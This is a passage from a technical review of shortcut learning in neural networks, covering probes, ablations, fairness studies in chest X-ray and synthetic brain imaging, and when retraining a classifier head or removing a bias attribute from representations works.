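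When the input has only two dimensions, a plot can show the decision rule along with the data, so it is direct evidence of what the classifier relies on. Le and colleagues used two interlocking crescents whose horizontal position was strongly correlated with the class. A standard network learned an almost vertical boundary, which means it relied mainly on horizontal position. When half of its weights were removed at random, the boundary curved, and adding their contrastive loss gave a curved boundary with a wide margin.

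### Probes, edits and ablations

For real images, measurements can replace the visual judgement. For example, training new linear and nonlinear probes before and after an intervention shows how much the attribute's decodability changed.

Clustering in the original representation avoids the distortions of t-SNE, but it can't replace a probe within one class. The eight CelebA clusters that Le and colleagues found were 97.3% pure in gender, but they were also 97.0% pure in hair colour. By the group sizes the paper gives, the two attributes agree in 96.4% of the training images, so clusters that followed hair colour perfectly would be 96.4% pure in gender even if the network had ignored gender. The high purity therefore doesn't show which attribute the clusters follow. A probe trained to predict gender from non-blond faces alone, with equal numbers of men and women, would not have this ambiguity.

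Counterfactual edits measure reliance directly. If an edit changes only the bias attribute and turns an image x into x′, the score of a two-class linear head changes by

w·(φ(x′) − φ(x)),

where w is the difference between the weights for the two classes. The difference φ(x′) − φ(x) shows how the representation responds to the attribute, and its product with w shows how much of that response reaches the prediction. In the two-feature example, changing a from −1 to +1 moves the representation by (0, 6). The score of the core-only head then changes by 0, while that of the equal-weight head changes by 6.

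Such edits are simple in Waterbirds and CIFAR-10S, where researchers control the background or the colour. They are harder for faces, because software that changes a person's apparent gender may also change their hair.

Ablating the bias direction requires no edited images. As in amnesic probing, the test deletes the direction from the representation and passes the result to the original head without retraining it. If u is a unit vector along the difference between the two bias groups and μ is the average representation, the score of a linear head with weights w on a representation h changes by −(w·u)[u·(h − μ)]. The ablation therefore has no effect on a head whose weights are perpendicular to u. In the two-feature example, deleting h₂ leaves the core-only head's predictions unchanged. The equal-weight head then makes the same predictions as the core-only head and gains 76 points on bias-conflicting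 examples, which shows that it had relied on the shortcut.

As with LEACE, the direction has to come from balanced groups. Otherwise the ablation would also delete part of the core feature, and a head that ignores the attribute would seem to depend on it. If deleting the direction has no effect, a new probe should confirm that the attribute is gone, because the head may still use it through another direction that the ablation missed.

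## Tests in medical imaging

A patient's age, sex and race are harder cases than the background in Waterbirds, because they can be shortcuts and also carry real evidence about disease. For example, breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a classifier that ignored these attributes might be less accurate. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore use the term "shortcut learning" only when an attribute's effect makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

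Networks can often read these attributes from scans. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a chest X-ray model with three radiologists on 480 images and reports that the model encodes age, sex and race "beyond human levels". The ease of doing this varies, however. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.986 for classifiers that predict a patient's group, across eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute. The law of total probability shows why this matters:

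p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) p(a | x).

A classifier can apply a different rule to each group if the image x reveals the group a. Otherwise, it has to apply the same mixture of the groups' rules to everyone.

Most of the studies below measure fairness by equalized odds, which requires a classifier to flag the same share of patients with the disease in every group (the true-positive rate) and the same share of patients without it (the false-positive rate). A shortcut can make these rates unequal, but so can wrong labels, poor images or a disease that looks different in different groups.

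### Race and sex in chest X-ray features

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect 14 conditions in scans from CheXpert (127,118 scans) and MIMIC-CXR (183,207 scans). They then froze each feature extractor and trained a new last layer to predict race. The table gives the new layer's AUROC for each group on CheXpert.

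| Feature extractor | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained only on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Probes predicted race as accurately from the features of a network never trained on X-rays as from the features of the disease classifier. A high probe score therefore does not show that training to detect disease caused the classifier to represent race.

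The researchers also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Race and sex became much easier to decode, but disease detection hardly changed. In a principal component analysis of this network, the first component mostly captured sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. Principal components are always perpendicular, so this separation alone does not prove that the disease head ignores race.

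Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which check whether two samples have the same distribution, gave more specific evidence. In the ordinary disease classifier, the groups differed little along the main disease direction, and only the comparison of Asian and Black patients was significant (p = 0.019). However, the final scores for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, differed significantly between Black and White patients (p = 0.00025) but not between men and women. Because these tests compare different patients, they cannot distinguish the classifier's reliance on race from differences in how the disease looks.

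The error rates also had more than one cause. On CheXpert, the classifier wrongly gave the label "no finding" to 23% of Black patients with an abnormality, compared with 20% of White patients. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set to match the groups in size, age and disease rates, the figure for Black patients fell to 20%. The composition of the test set explains this gap, so removing race from the features would not have addressed its cause. Resampling did not help with pleural effusion. The classifier detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients, and the researchers could not establish the cause of this difference.

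### Turning the encoding up and down

Shortcut testing, a method from Brown and colleagues, varies how strongly a network encodes an attribute and measures the effect on fairness. It adds a second head that predicts age and multiplies the gradient from this head to the feature extractor by a chosen factor. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age, and a negative one weakens it by gradient reversal. Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks for each test, using five random seeds for each of 25 factors.

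The study measured how strongly each network encoded age by training a new linear age predictor on its frozen features, where lower error meant stronger encoding. It measured unfairness by how steeply the true-positive and false-positive rates changed with age. If classifiers use age as a shortcut, those that encode age more strongly should be less fair.

The first task was to detect pleural effusion in the NIH ChestX-ray14 dataset. The researchers also discarded some training images to create one set with a stronger link between age and effusion and another with almost none. A positive correlation in the table means that stronger encoding went with greater unfairness.

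| Training set | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation of encoding and unfairness | AUROC for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 (p = 0.016) | 0.882 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 (p < 0.001) | 0.901 |
| Balanced | About zero | −0.12 (p = 0.22) | 0.883 |

On the biased set, gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness and only slightly reduced performance, which supports removing age information. But balancing the data worked better and did not require the network to unlearn age. Among networks whose age predictions were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years on average, performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age after balanced training and by about 47% per decade after biased training. Networks that encode age equally well can be almost perfectly fair or very unfair, depending on their training data.

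The results for race gave stronger support for removing the attribute. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert, the correlation between race encoding and unfairness was 0.47, and some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and performed as well.

In a skin-disease classifier, by contrast, changing the encoding of age had no significant effect on fairness for acne (correlation 0.18, p = 0.07). Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the classifier encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. But the correlation is not much smaller than the 0.22 for the original X-rays, so the results don't clearly separate a classifier that uses a shortcut from one that doesn't. Gradient scaling also retrains the whole feature extractor, so it may change core features as well as the encoding of age.

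### Comparing image regions

OSCAR, a method from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compares which parts of an image influence different networks. It uses the network under test, a second network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a third that predicts the bias attribute. For each one, it ranks the image regions by their estimated contribution to the prediction and takes the median rank over the test images. It then uses linear regression to subtract whatever the balanced network's ranking explains from the other two rankings, and correlates the remainders:

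ρ = corr(e_test, e_attribute).

A high value means that the tested network and the attribute predictor favour the same regions for reasons the task itself does not explain.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert, with sex as the bias attribute. When only 50 of 10,000 training images were bias-conflicting, ρ was 0.91, and it fell towards zero as they added more. The AUROC of a linear probe for sex fell only from 0.924 with the most biased data to 0.909 with balanced data, although worst-group accuracy was much higher after balanced training. The encoding was less stable in InceptionV3, another image network, where the probe's AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.758.

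Overlapping regions do not prove that a classifier relies on the attribute, so Achara and colleagues also intervened. Without retraining, they weakened the features from regions aligned with the attribute predictor and strengthened those from regions aligned with the balanced network. On CelebA hair colour, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while randomly rearranged weights gave an average of 21.1%. On the X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and with InceptionV3 it fell slightly. The researchers suggest this is because effusions do not appear in one fixed place. Signs of sex may also be spread across the chest, in which case no set of regions contains only the shortcut.

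### Synthetic brain images with a known bias

Real scans may contain biases that nobody has recorded. To avoid this problem, Stanley, Souza and colleagues generated 2,002 three-dimensional brain images for *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023). A small deformation in one region represented disease. A second deformation, in another region, was the bias attribute and appeared in 70% of diseased brains and 30% of healthy ones. They made three versions of the same brains, with the bias deformation near the disease region, far from it, or absent. Any increase in the gap between the groups relative to the third version must come from the bias deformation.

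They compared three remedies. Reweighting gives each example a weight that depends on its group and class. Unlearning removes the bias attribute adversarially with a confusion loss, similar to the method of Alvi and colleagues. The third remedy trains a separate network for each bias group. The table shows how many percentage points the bias deformation added to the gaps between groups.

| Method | Near: true-positive gap | Near: false-positive gap | Far: true-positive gap | Far: false-positive gap |
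|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Reweighting | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Unlearning | 12.2 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Separate networks | −2.3 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −1.5 |

Reweighting almost eliminated the gaps. Unlearning left more than half of them when the bias was near the disease, even though the network could no longer predict the bias group better than chance. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the bias and disease features were too similar to separate.

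Their error rates also show that the removal was incomplete. After unlearning in the near version, the network classified about 73% of the bias group as diseased, but only 33% of the other group. Because the groups are the same size, guessing a brain's group from its disease prediction alone would be right about 70% of the time. The representation therefore still contained information that the bias predictor did not detect. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting this unlearning procedure, but it does not test the effect of complete removal.

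Unlearning also did harm on the version without a bias deformation, where it lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3%, while reweighting left accuracy unchanged.

The small numbers for separate networks are misleading because they are relative to separate networks trained without the bias deformation, which already had gaps of 22.9 and 18.7 points. Each network learned from a group in which either 70% or 30% of the brains were diseased, so it favoured the more common class. Wang and colleagues' method adds the scores of its per-domain heads, which cancels such preferences, but here each network classified only its own group.

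### When disease rates differ between groups

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, explain why complete removal is costly in such data. If the representation is independent of the attribute, the classifier must give positive predictions equally often in every group. If the true disease rates are π₀ and π₁, the groups' error rates e₀ and e₁ then satisfy

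e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

In the synthetic brains, the disease rates in the two groups were 70% and 30%, so completely removing the attribute would make the groups' error rates add up to at least 40%. After unlearning in the near version, they added up to 27%, which confirms that the attribute had not been completely removed.

Complete mixing, which requires independence only within each class, avoids this bound and guarantees equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues tested both aims on CheXpert, after discarding half of the women with the disease to widen the gap in disease rates between men and women. The calibration gap in the table compares how far the average predicted risk is from the actual disease rate for men and for women, and is the difference between the two.

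| Task | Aim | AUROC for disease | AUROC of probe for sex | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs | Standard training | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Fluid in the lungs | Removal overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Fluid in the lungs | Mixing within classes | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart | Standard training | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
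| Enlarged heart | Removal overall | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart | Mixing within classes | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The researchers warn that removal can create new bias, and on one of their non-image datasets it raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. But on the X-rays, even overall removal halved the gap, perhaps because the removal was only partial. If equal error rates matter more than calibration, these results favour weakening the encoding of sex, preferably within each class.

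### Linear removal from pretrained X-ray features

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed patient attributes from the frozen features of six pretrained models. For each of 24 attributes, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear regression could predict from that attribute, then trained new linear classifiers for ten findings in MIMIC-CXR.

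A probe decoded sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the average AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001. For race, the probe's AUROC was 0.83, and removal lowered the average by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The strength of the association between attribute and finding explained about half of the variation in these drops, and encoding strength explained almost no additional variation. Because the researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, a small drop shows that a classifier can perform nearly as well without the attribute, but it does not show that the original classifier did not use it.

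Removing race also barely changed the difference in AUROC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, however, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from CheXpert features, and this reduced the gaps between age groups in how often a classifier called sick patients healthy.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different attributes and different measures. If a head adds a constant to the score of every patient in one group, more patients in that group will cross a fixed threshold, but their ranking within the group, and therefore the group's AUROC, stays the same. Such a shortcut can change error rates at a fixed threshold without changing the AUROC gap that Kim and colleagues measured.

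### Fairness at new hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for removing the bias attribute. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. They measured fairness as the difference between groups in the rate of the more harmful kind of error, such as missing a disease.

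Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to be less fair. The correlation between encoding strength and unfairness was 0.82 for age with the label "no finding", 0.71 for race with pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. These correlations alone do not show that encoding causes unfairness, since a change in training settings may affect both.

On new images from the same hospital, removing the attribute worked but was not necessary. With standard training, the rate of missed cardiomegaly differed by 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Gradient reversal could close this gap with little loss of AUROC, but so could group DRO, which does not require the network to unlearn the attribute.

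Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Fairness in the original data did not reliably predict fairness in the other datasets. Across 16 combinations of label and attribute, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.98 to −0.50, and was negative in five. One "no finding" classifier trained on CheXpert treated men and women almost equally on that dataset, but on MIMIC-CXR it called sick women healthy 3.2 percentage points more often than sick men.

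The researchers next compared ways to choose a network without data from the new hospital. Among networks with adequate overall performance, choosing the one whose features revealed the attribute least led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one that was fairest in the original data. Of the six training methods, gradient reversal had the smallest average gap across 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the certainty, because they appear to treat 1,000 resamples of these 42 combinations as independent observations. Fairer networks tended to have larger calibration gaps between groups in the original data.

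The advantage of gradient reversal is surprising because Parikh and colleagues also proved that, if only the groups' disease rates change between hospitals, mixing within classes still holds at the new hospital but overall removal does not. Yet in tests by Yang and colleagues, ordinary adversarial removal transferred better than a class-conditional form. Their hospitals differed in the images as well as in disease rates, so the proof's assumption did not hold.

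## When each strategy should work

Asaad and colleagues compared last-layer retraining with the mixing method *Correct-N-Contrast* when only the validation set has attribute labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies from their comparison and the scores Kirichenko and colleagues reported for retraining.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
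| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 86.3% | 63.9% |
| *Correct-N-Contrast* | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| Last-layer retraining, as reported by Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |

Mixing leads on two of the three datasets in Asaad and colleagues' comparison, but retraining leads on two if Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining scores replace theirs. The two sets of retraining scores differ by six points on CivilComments, which is more than retraining and mixing differ on any dataset.

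The comparison has other flaws too. Retraining fits its head on the validation images, whereas mixing uses them only to choose settings. Asaad and colleagues took most of their baselines from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, but they took the mixing scores from a separate source, which they included because its training settings were similar. So these benchmarks don't show that one strategy is better in general. Which one should work depends on what the network has learned, how strong the bias is, and who will use the features.

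### Whether the network has learned the core feature

A new head can only use what the representation contains. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied when standard training produces core features that a new head can use. In their model, the training data follow

y = x₁·β + ε_core and x₂ = yγ + ε_bias,

where x₁ holds the core features, x₂ holds the bias features, and β and γ are vectors of length one. The noise terms have variances η²_core and η²_bias. At test time, x₂ is pure noise.

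Both x₁·β and x₂·γ are noisy estimates of y during training. The most accurate combination gives the core estimate the weight

α = η²_bias / (η²_core + η²_bias)

and the bias estimate the weight 1 − α. Suppose the network merges the two into a single feature with these weights. A new head can multiply this feature by 1/α to restore the core part to full size, but this also multiplies the useless bias part. The expected squared error becomes

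η²_core (1 + η²_core/η²_bias),

where η²_core alone is the lowest possible error. If the core noise has a tenth of the variance of the bias noise, the error is 10% above the minimum. If the variances are equal, it is twice the minimum.

Ye and colleagues proved that this expression is an upper limit for a two-layer linear network after long training if the core feature is the less noisy one. They also proved that the error can be much larger than the minimum if the core feature is the noisier one. This happens because the network has merged the features. If each had its own coordinate, a new head could drop the bias feature without losing the core feature.

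The researchers tested the theory by flipping some of the labels in the training data and in the data for the new head, while keeping the test labels correct. In Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the label in 5% of the training images, so the theory predicts that training on Waterbirds will do harm once more than about 5% of the labels are wrong. With no flipped labels, this training improved worst-group accuracy after the head was retrained by 1.8 points over the original ImageNet features. With 6% of labels flipped, it did harm, and with 10% flipped, it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. On CelebA, where the researchers had set the bias attribute to disagree with the label in 6% of images, training still helped slightly with 10% of labels flipped, so the threshold is not exact.

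Their remedy protects part of the representation from the labels by freezing a quarter of it to the main directions of variation in the pretrained features and training the rest in the standard way. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, this gave 92.4% accuracy on the worse of the two backgrounds, compared with 87.6% for standard training. But using only frozen pretrained features gave 93.1%, probably because ImageNet features already describe birds well. They are less suitable for hair colour. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a new head on untouched ImageNet features reached 73.1% on CelebA, compared with 88.3% after the network had also trained on CelebA.

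A perfect correlation can prevent a network from learning a difficult core feature at all. In the hardest version of Dominoes, the core feature is a photograph of a car or truck. After a network was trained on this version with perfect correlation, a new head fitted to it did only about as well as a new head fitted to a control network trained on the digits alone. The head on the control network scored 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

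### How a shortcut slows core learning

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used artificial data made of +1 and −1 values to study the effect of correlation strength. In one task, the label was the product of ten such values, and the bias attribute was the product of four others. A product of fewer values is easier to learn, so the network learned the bias attribute first.

This slows core learning because the network already classifies most examples correctly. Let ρ be the share of bias-aligned examples. A network that uses the shortcut with the right confidence gives the wrong label a probability of 1 − ρ on bias-aligned examples and ρ on the others. These probabilities determine how strongly each example affects training, and their average is

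ρ(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)ρ = 2ρ(1 − ρ).

Without the correlation, the average would be ½, so the correlation multiplies the gradient for the core feature by 4ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0.19 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.04 at ρ = 0.99. Given unlimited new examples, the network still learned the core feature perfectly at 99% correlation, but took much longer. With limited data, the slower learning reduced final accuracy.

The shortcut also remained in the representation after the network had learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simplified loss,

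−ρ log σ(c + s) − (1 − ρ) log σ(c − s),

where σ is the logistic function, and c and s are the contributions of the core feature and the shortcut to the score. When c is zero, the best value of s is log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). When c is large, the best s is still half of that. At 95% correlation, it falls from 2.94 only to 1.47, so training has little reason to erase the shortcut. At 60%, it falls from 0.41 to 0.20. In the experiments, the shortcut likewise faded at about 60% correlation but persisted at high correlations, even with a penalty on the weights.

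Retraining the last layer can work even when the network still encodes the shortcut. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, largely separate groups of neurons encoded the core feature and the shortcut, and retraining the last layer improved accuracy mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut neurons. They found signs of the same separation in image networks. However, the artificial data favour this outcome because the two features depend on different parts of the input.

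LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a shortcut can delay learning of the core feature for an entire training run. Their label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, each +1 or −1. It depends on whether the inputs differ, and neither input predicts it alone. A third input is the shortcut, and the rest are noise. They trained a two-layer network for about as long as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones.

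In the proof, the shortcut weights grow exponentially at first. The network then classifies most examples so confidently that the gradient for XOR almost vanishes, and the weights that would detect XOR stay small. The theorem does not cover a new head, but these small weights would give it only a weak XOR signal.

The theorem requires the share of bias-conflicting examples to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough fixed share of these examples, the shortcut weights grew too large and then shrank, and some neurons learned XOR. The network eventually classified both groups correctly but kept the shortcut in other neurons. In a simplified model of one neuron, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2ρ(1 − ρ) log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. The rate is 0.28 at 95% correlation and about 20 times slower, 0.014, at 99.9%.

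If the finished representation lacks the core feature, deleting the shortcut from it does not help, because nothing useful remains. The feature extractor has to change, and balanced training or mixing can change it if there are enough bias-conflicting examples.

### How strongly the attribute predicts the label

Complete removal has a cost that depends on the strength of the bias. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved a limit that holds for any representation h. It follows in two steps:

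I(h; y) ≤ I(h; a, y) = I(h; a) + I(h; y | a) ≤ I(h; a) + H(y | a).

The first step holds because h cannot carry more information about y alone than about a and y together. The second holds because h cannot reveal more about y than the uncertainty H(y | a) that remains once a is known. If the attribute fixes the label, this uncertainty is zero and

I(h; y) ≤ I(h; a).

Removing all information about the attribute then removes all information about the label, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

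The limit also matters for weaker correlations. If two labels are equally common and an example's label matches its attribute in 95% of cases, H(y | a) is 0.20 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for the label's total entropy. A representation with no information about the attribute can therefore carry at most 29% of the information about the label.

These quantities refer to the biased data. If the groups are balanced, H(y | a) equals the label's total uncertainty, and removing the attribute need not lose any label information. Mixing within classes can also preserve more label information on biased data. But when the attribute determines a two-valued label, each class contains only one attribute value, so there are no pairs with different attribute values to mix and no bias-conflicting examples to balance the training set with.

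Li and colleagues created this situation in CelebA by discarding every blond man and non-blond woman from the training set, which left 89,754 images. They compared standard training with six methods for reducing bias, including the per-domain heads of Wang and colleagues and the method of Nam and colleagues. On bias-conflicting test images, standard training had an accuracy of 33.9% and the six methods ranged from 29.1% to 33.9%, all worse than guessing.

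The researchers also estimated that the representations contained 0.57 units of information about gender with standard training and 0.55 to 0.57 with the other methods. They measured this on the training images, where hair colour and gender coincide, so any representation that perfectly separates the hair colours there must contain all 0.57 units. The estimate therefore cannot show whether a method removed gender while keeping hair colour, but the test accuracies show that none did.

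When Li and colleagues added bias-conflicting images back in steps, accuracy improved for every method. Each method had a breaking point, a level of bias beyond which it did no better than standard training. They found the same pattern in census data, where the task was to predict income and the bias attribute was sex. With no bias-conflicting training records, standard training classified 1.2% of the bias-conflicting test records correctly, and none of the six methods exceeded 1.5%.

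Outside data can overcome this limit. Last-layer retraining still worked fairly well when colour determined the label in the training set of five-class Colored MNIST, because it fitted the head on a separate validation set in which colour and digit were independent. Removal methods can also use outside data. *SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) trained a filter that deletes the attribute from the input image and preserves everything else as far as possible. On another version of Colored MNIST, the filter withstood stronger bias than existing methods, and when trained on a broader distribution of images, it did not fail at any level of bias.

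### Whether the core and bias directions overlap

In the earlier two-feature example, the core and bias features had separate coordinates, so a head could ignore one without losing any of the other. In Klein's restaurant reviews, by contrast, the two directions overlapped strongly. To see what such an overlap does, let the two directions have a cosine of 0.8:

h₁ = 0.6y + noise and h₂ = 0.8y + 3a + noise.

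The noise terms are independent and have variance 1, as before. The core signal still has length 1, but most of it now lies along the bias direction.

Projecting out the bias direction deletes h₂ and leaves h₁. Accuracy is then Φ(0.6) = 72.6% in every group, down from 84.1% without the overlap. The alternative is to keep both coordinates and fit a least-squares head on balanced groups. The best weights are proportional to 0.6 on h₁ and 0.08 on h₂, which gives the score

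0.424y + 0.24a + noise with standard deviation 0.605.

The head still relies on the attribute because h₂ contains useful evidence about the label, and the head cannot use that evidence without also picking up some of the attribute.

| Classifier | Bias-aligned groups | Bias-conflicting groups | Balanced average | Predictions that flip when only a flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, biased data | >99.9% | 4.1% | 52.0% | 95.9% |
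| Least squares, balanced data | 86.4% | 61.9% | 74.2% | 24.4% |
| Bias direction projected out | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 0% |

Retraining on balanced data gives higher average accuracy than projection but lower worst-group accuracy. A classifier head can therefore still use the attribute even when trained on balanced groups, which fits Klein's results.

In this example, the classifier can avoid the shortcut without a change to the representation. A linear head after a linear projection is equivalent to some linear head on the original features. Here that head has a weight of zero on h₂, and no linear head does better in the worst group. Retraining could find it by minimising the highest group loss instead of the average loss. For frozen features and linear heads, linear removal can therefore help training find a good head, but it cannot improve on the best head already available.

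A more flexible classifier can do better by using the attribute. If a is known, subtracting 3a from h₂ leaves only the core signal and noise, and accuracy returns to 84.1% in every group. The attribute is easy to infer from h. A classifier that finds the nearest of the four group averages and predicts that group's label is at least 83% accurate in every group. When the directions overlap, deleting the attribute can therefore discard information that would help to correct for it. Methods that encode an attribute and then cancel its effect rely on keeping this information.

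### Unknown and multiple attributes

Balancing groups requires knowing what the groups are. In Asaad and colleagues' comparison, last-layer retraining on CelebA reached 90.4% with attribute labels in both the training and validation sets, 86.3% with labels in the validation set only, and 73.7% with none. On Waterbirds, where the validation set is balanced, the method stayed at 89.0% without validation labels.

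Many methods instead guess the groups from the errors of a first network. Asaad and colleagues' own method does this by treating the images with the least confident predictions in each class as a likely bias-conflicting group. It then computes the loss on two batches, one with the usual bias and one with less, and minimises

L_less + β(L_less − L_biased).

With a positive β, this extrapolates beyond the less biased batch and can give the rare group more influence than balanced sampling would.

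On the ten-colour digits with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, the method's accuracy on an unbiased test set was 77.8% when it used true attribute labels and 77.3% when it used guessed groups. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own kind of image corruption, the figures were 45.3% and 39.9%. Guessing worked almost perfectly for colour, which is much easier to learn than the digit.

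The guessed group doesn't need to be complete. The training set of digits had 249 bias-conflicting images among 55,000. Selecting only about 28 images, nearly all of them bias-conflicting, still gave a final accuracy of about 70%, twice that of standard training. Selecting 1% of the images gave a group in which fewer than 40% were bias-conflicting.

When the shortcut is not much easier to learn than the core feature, a network's early errors may not reliably identify the bias-conflicting examples. Qiu and colleagues found this in an artificial dataset where the network learned both features gradually and at the same time. The overlap between the guessed and true groups (the number of examples in both divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5 on this dataset and on a harder version of Dominoes, and training with extra weight on the guessed groups did not improve worst-group accuracy.

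Wrong labels cause a similar problem, because a network's apparent errors then include images that it classified correctly but that were mislabeled. In Ye and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, the accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 93.3% to 78.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 10%. Another method, which concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, fell to 77.8%. Landbirds make up exactly 77.8% of the test images on each background, so this classifier was probably labeling every bird a landbird. Standard training fell only to 87.6%. All three methods were evaluated after last-layer retraining.

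Several known attributes create a different difficulty because they split the data into many small groups. With k two-valued attributes and two classes, there are 2^(k+1) groups, so ten attributes produce 2,048. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, and dividing them by age, beard and glasses would soon leave some groups empty. CivilComments has eight attributes, and a comment can mention several of them. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided listing every combination by assigning each comment to the smallest group that contained it, which balances the data only approximately.

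Removal scales more easily, since it can use one adversary or a few deleted directions per attribute. But it still requires labels for each attribute, and each deletion may also remove part of the core feature. Neither strategy protects against attributes that nobody has identified. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found with images of cars that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

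Randomising part of the image can break many correlations at once without group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head for an ImageNet network on images of objects against random backgrounds. The head became more accurate on such images and on objects pasted onto paintings, which were not in its training data. When they also trained it on ordinary images, accuracy on the original photographs hardly fell. The method requires a way to separate the object from its background, and there is no equally simple way to randomise a patient's age in an X-ray.

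### Reuse of the features

Last-layer retraining corrects only one classifier. If its developer shares the feature extractor, other people may discard the corrected head and train their own on biased data. In the original two-feature example, a new user who does this gets a head that is right on about 8% of bias-conflicting cases. If the developer had deleted h₂ before sharing the extractor, that user would get 84.1% accuracy in every group.

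Mixing can also remain after the head is replaced, as the experiment with *Correct-N-Contrast*'s frozen features showed. Reusing a representation is therefore a stronger reason to change it than improving the accuracy of a single finished classifier. Yang and colleagues' results at new hospitals support this only indirectly, because their classifiers kept their original heads.

The type of removal has to match what later users might do. LEACE does not stop a nonlinear head from recovering the attribute, and fine-tuning the extractor on biased images could teach it the attribute again. The image filter of Li and colleagues is also designed for reuse, but it works differently. It needs no task-specific labels, so different users can train different classifiers on the filtered images.

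No representation can suit every future task. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier proof that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions in every group, for all possible tasks. The guarantee fails most obviously when the task is to predict the attribute itself. They point out that the proof does not rule out a fair representation for a particular task. But an attribute that is a shortcut for one user may be the core feature for another. A representation that omits backgrounds would help with classifying birds but be useless for classifying their habitats.
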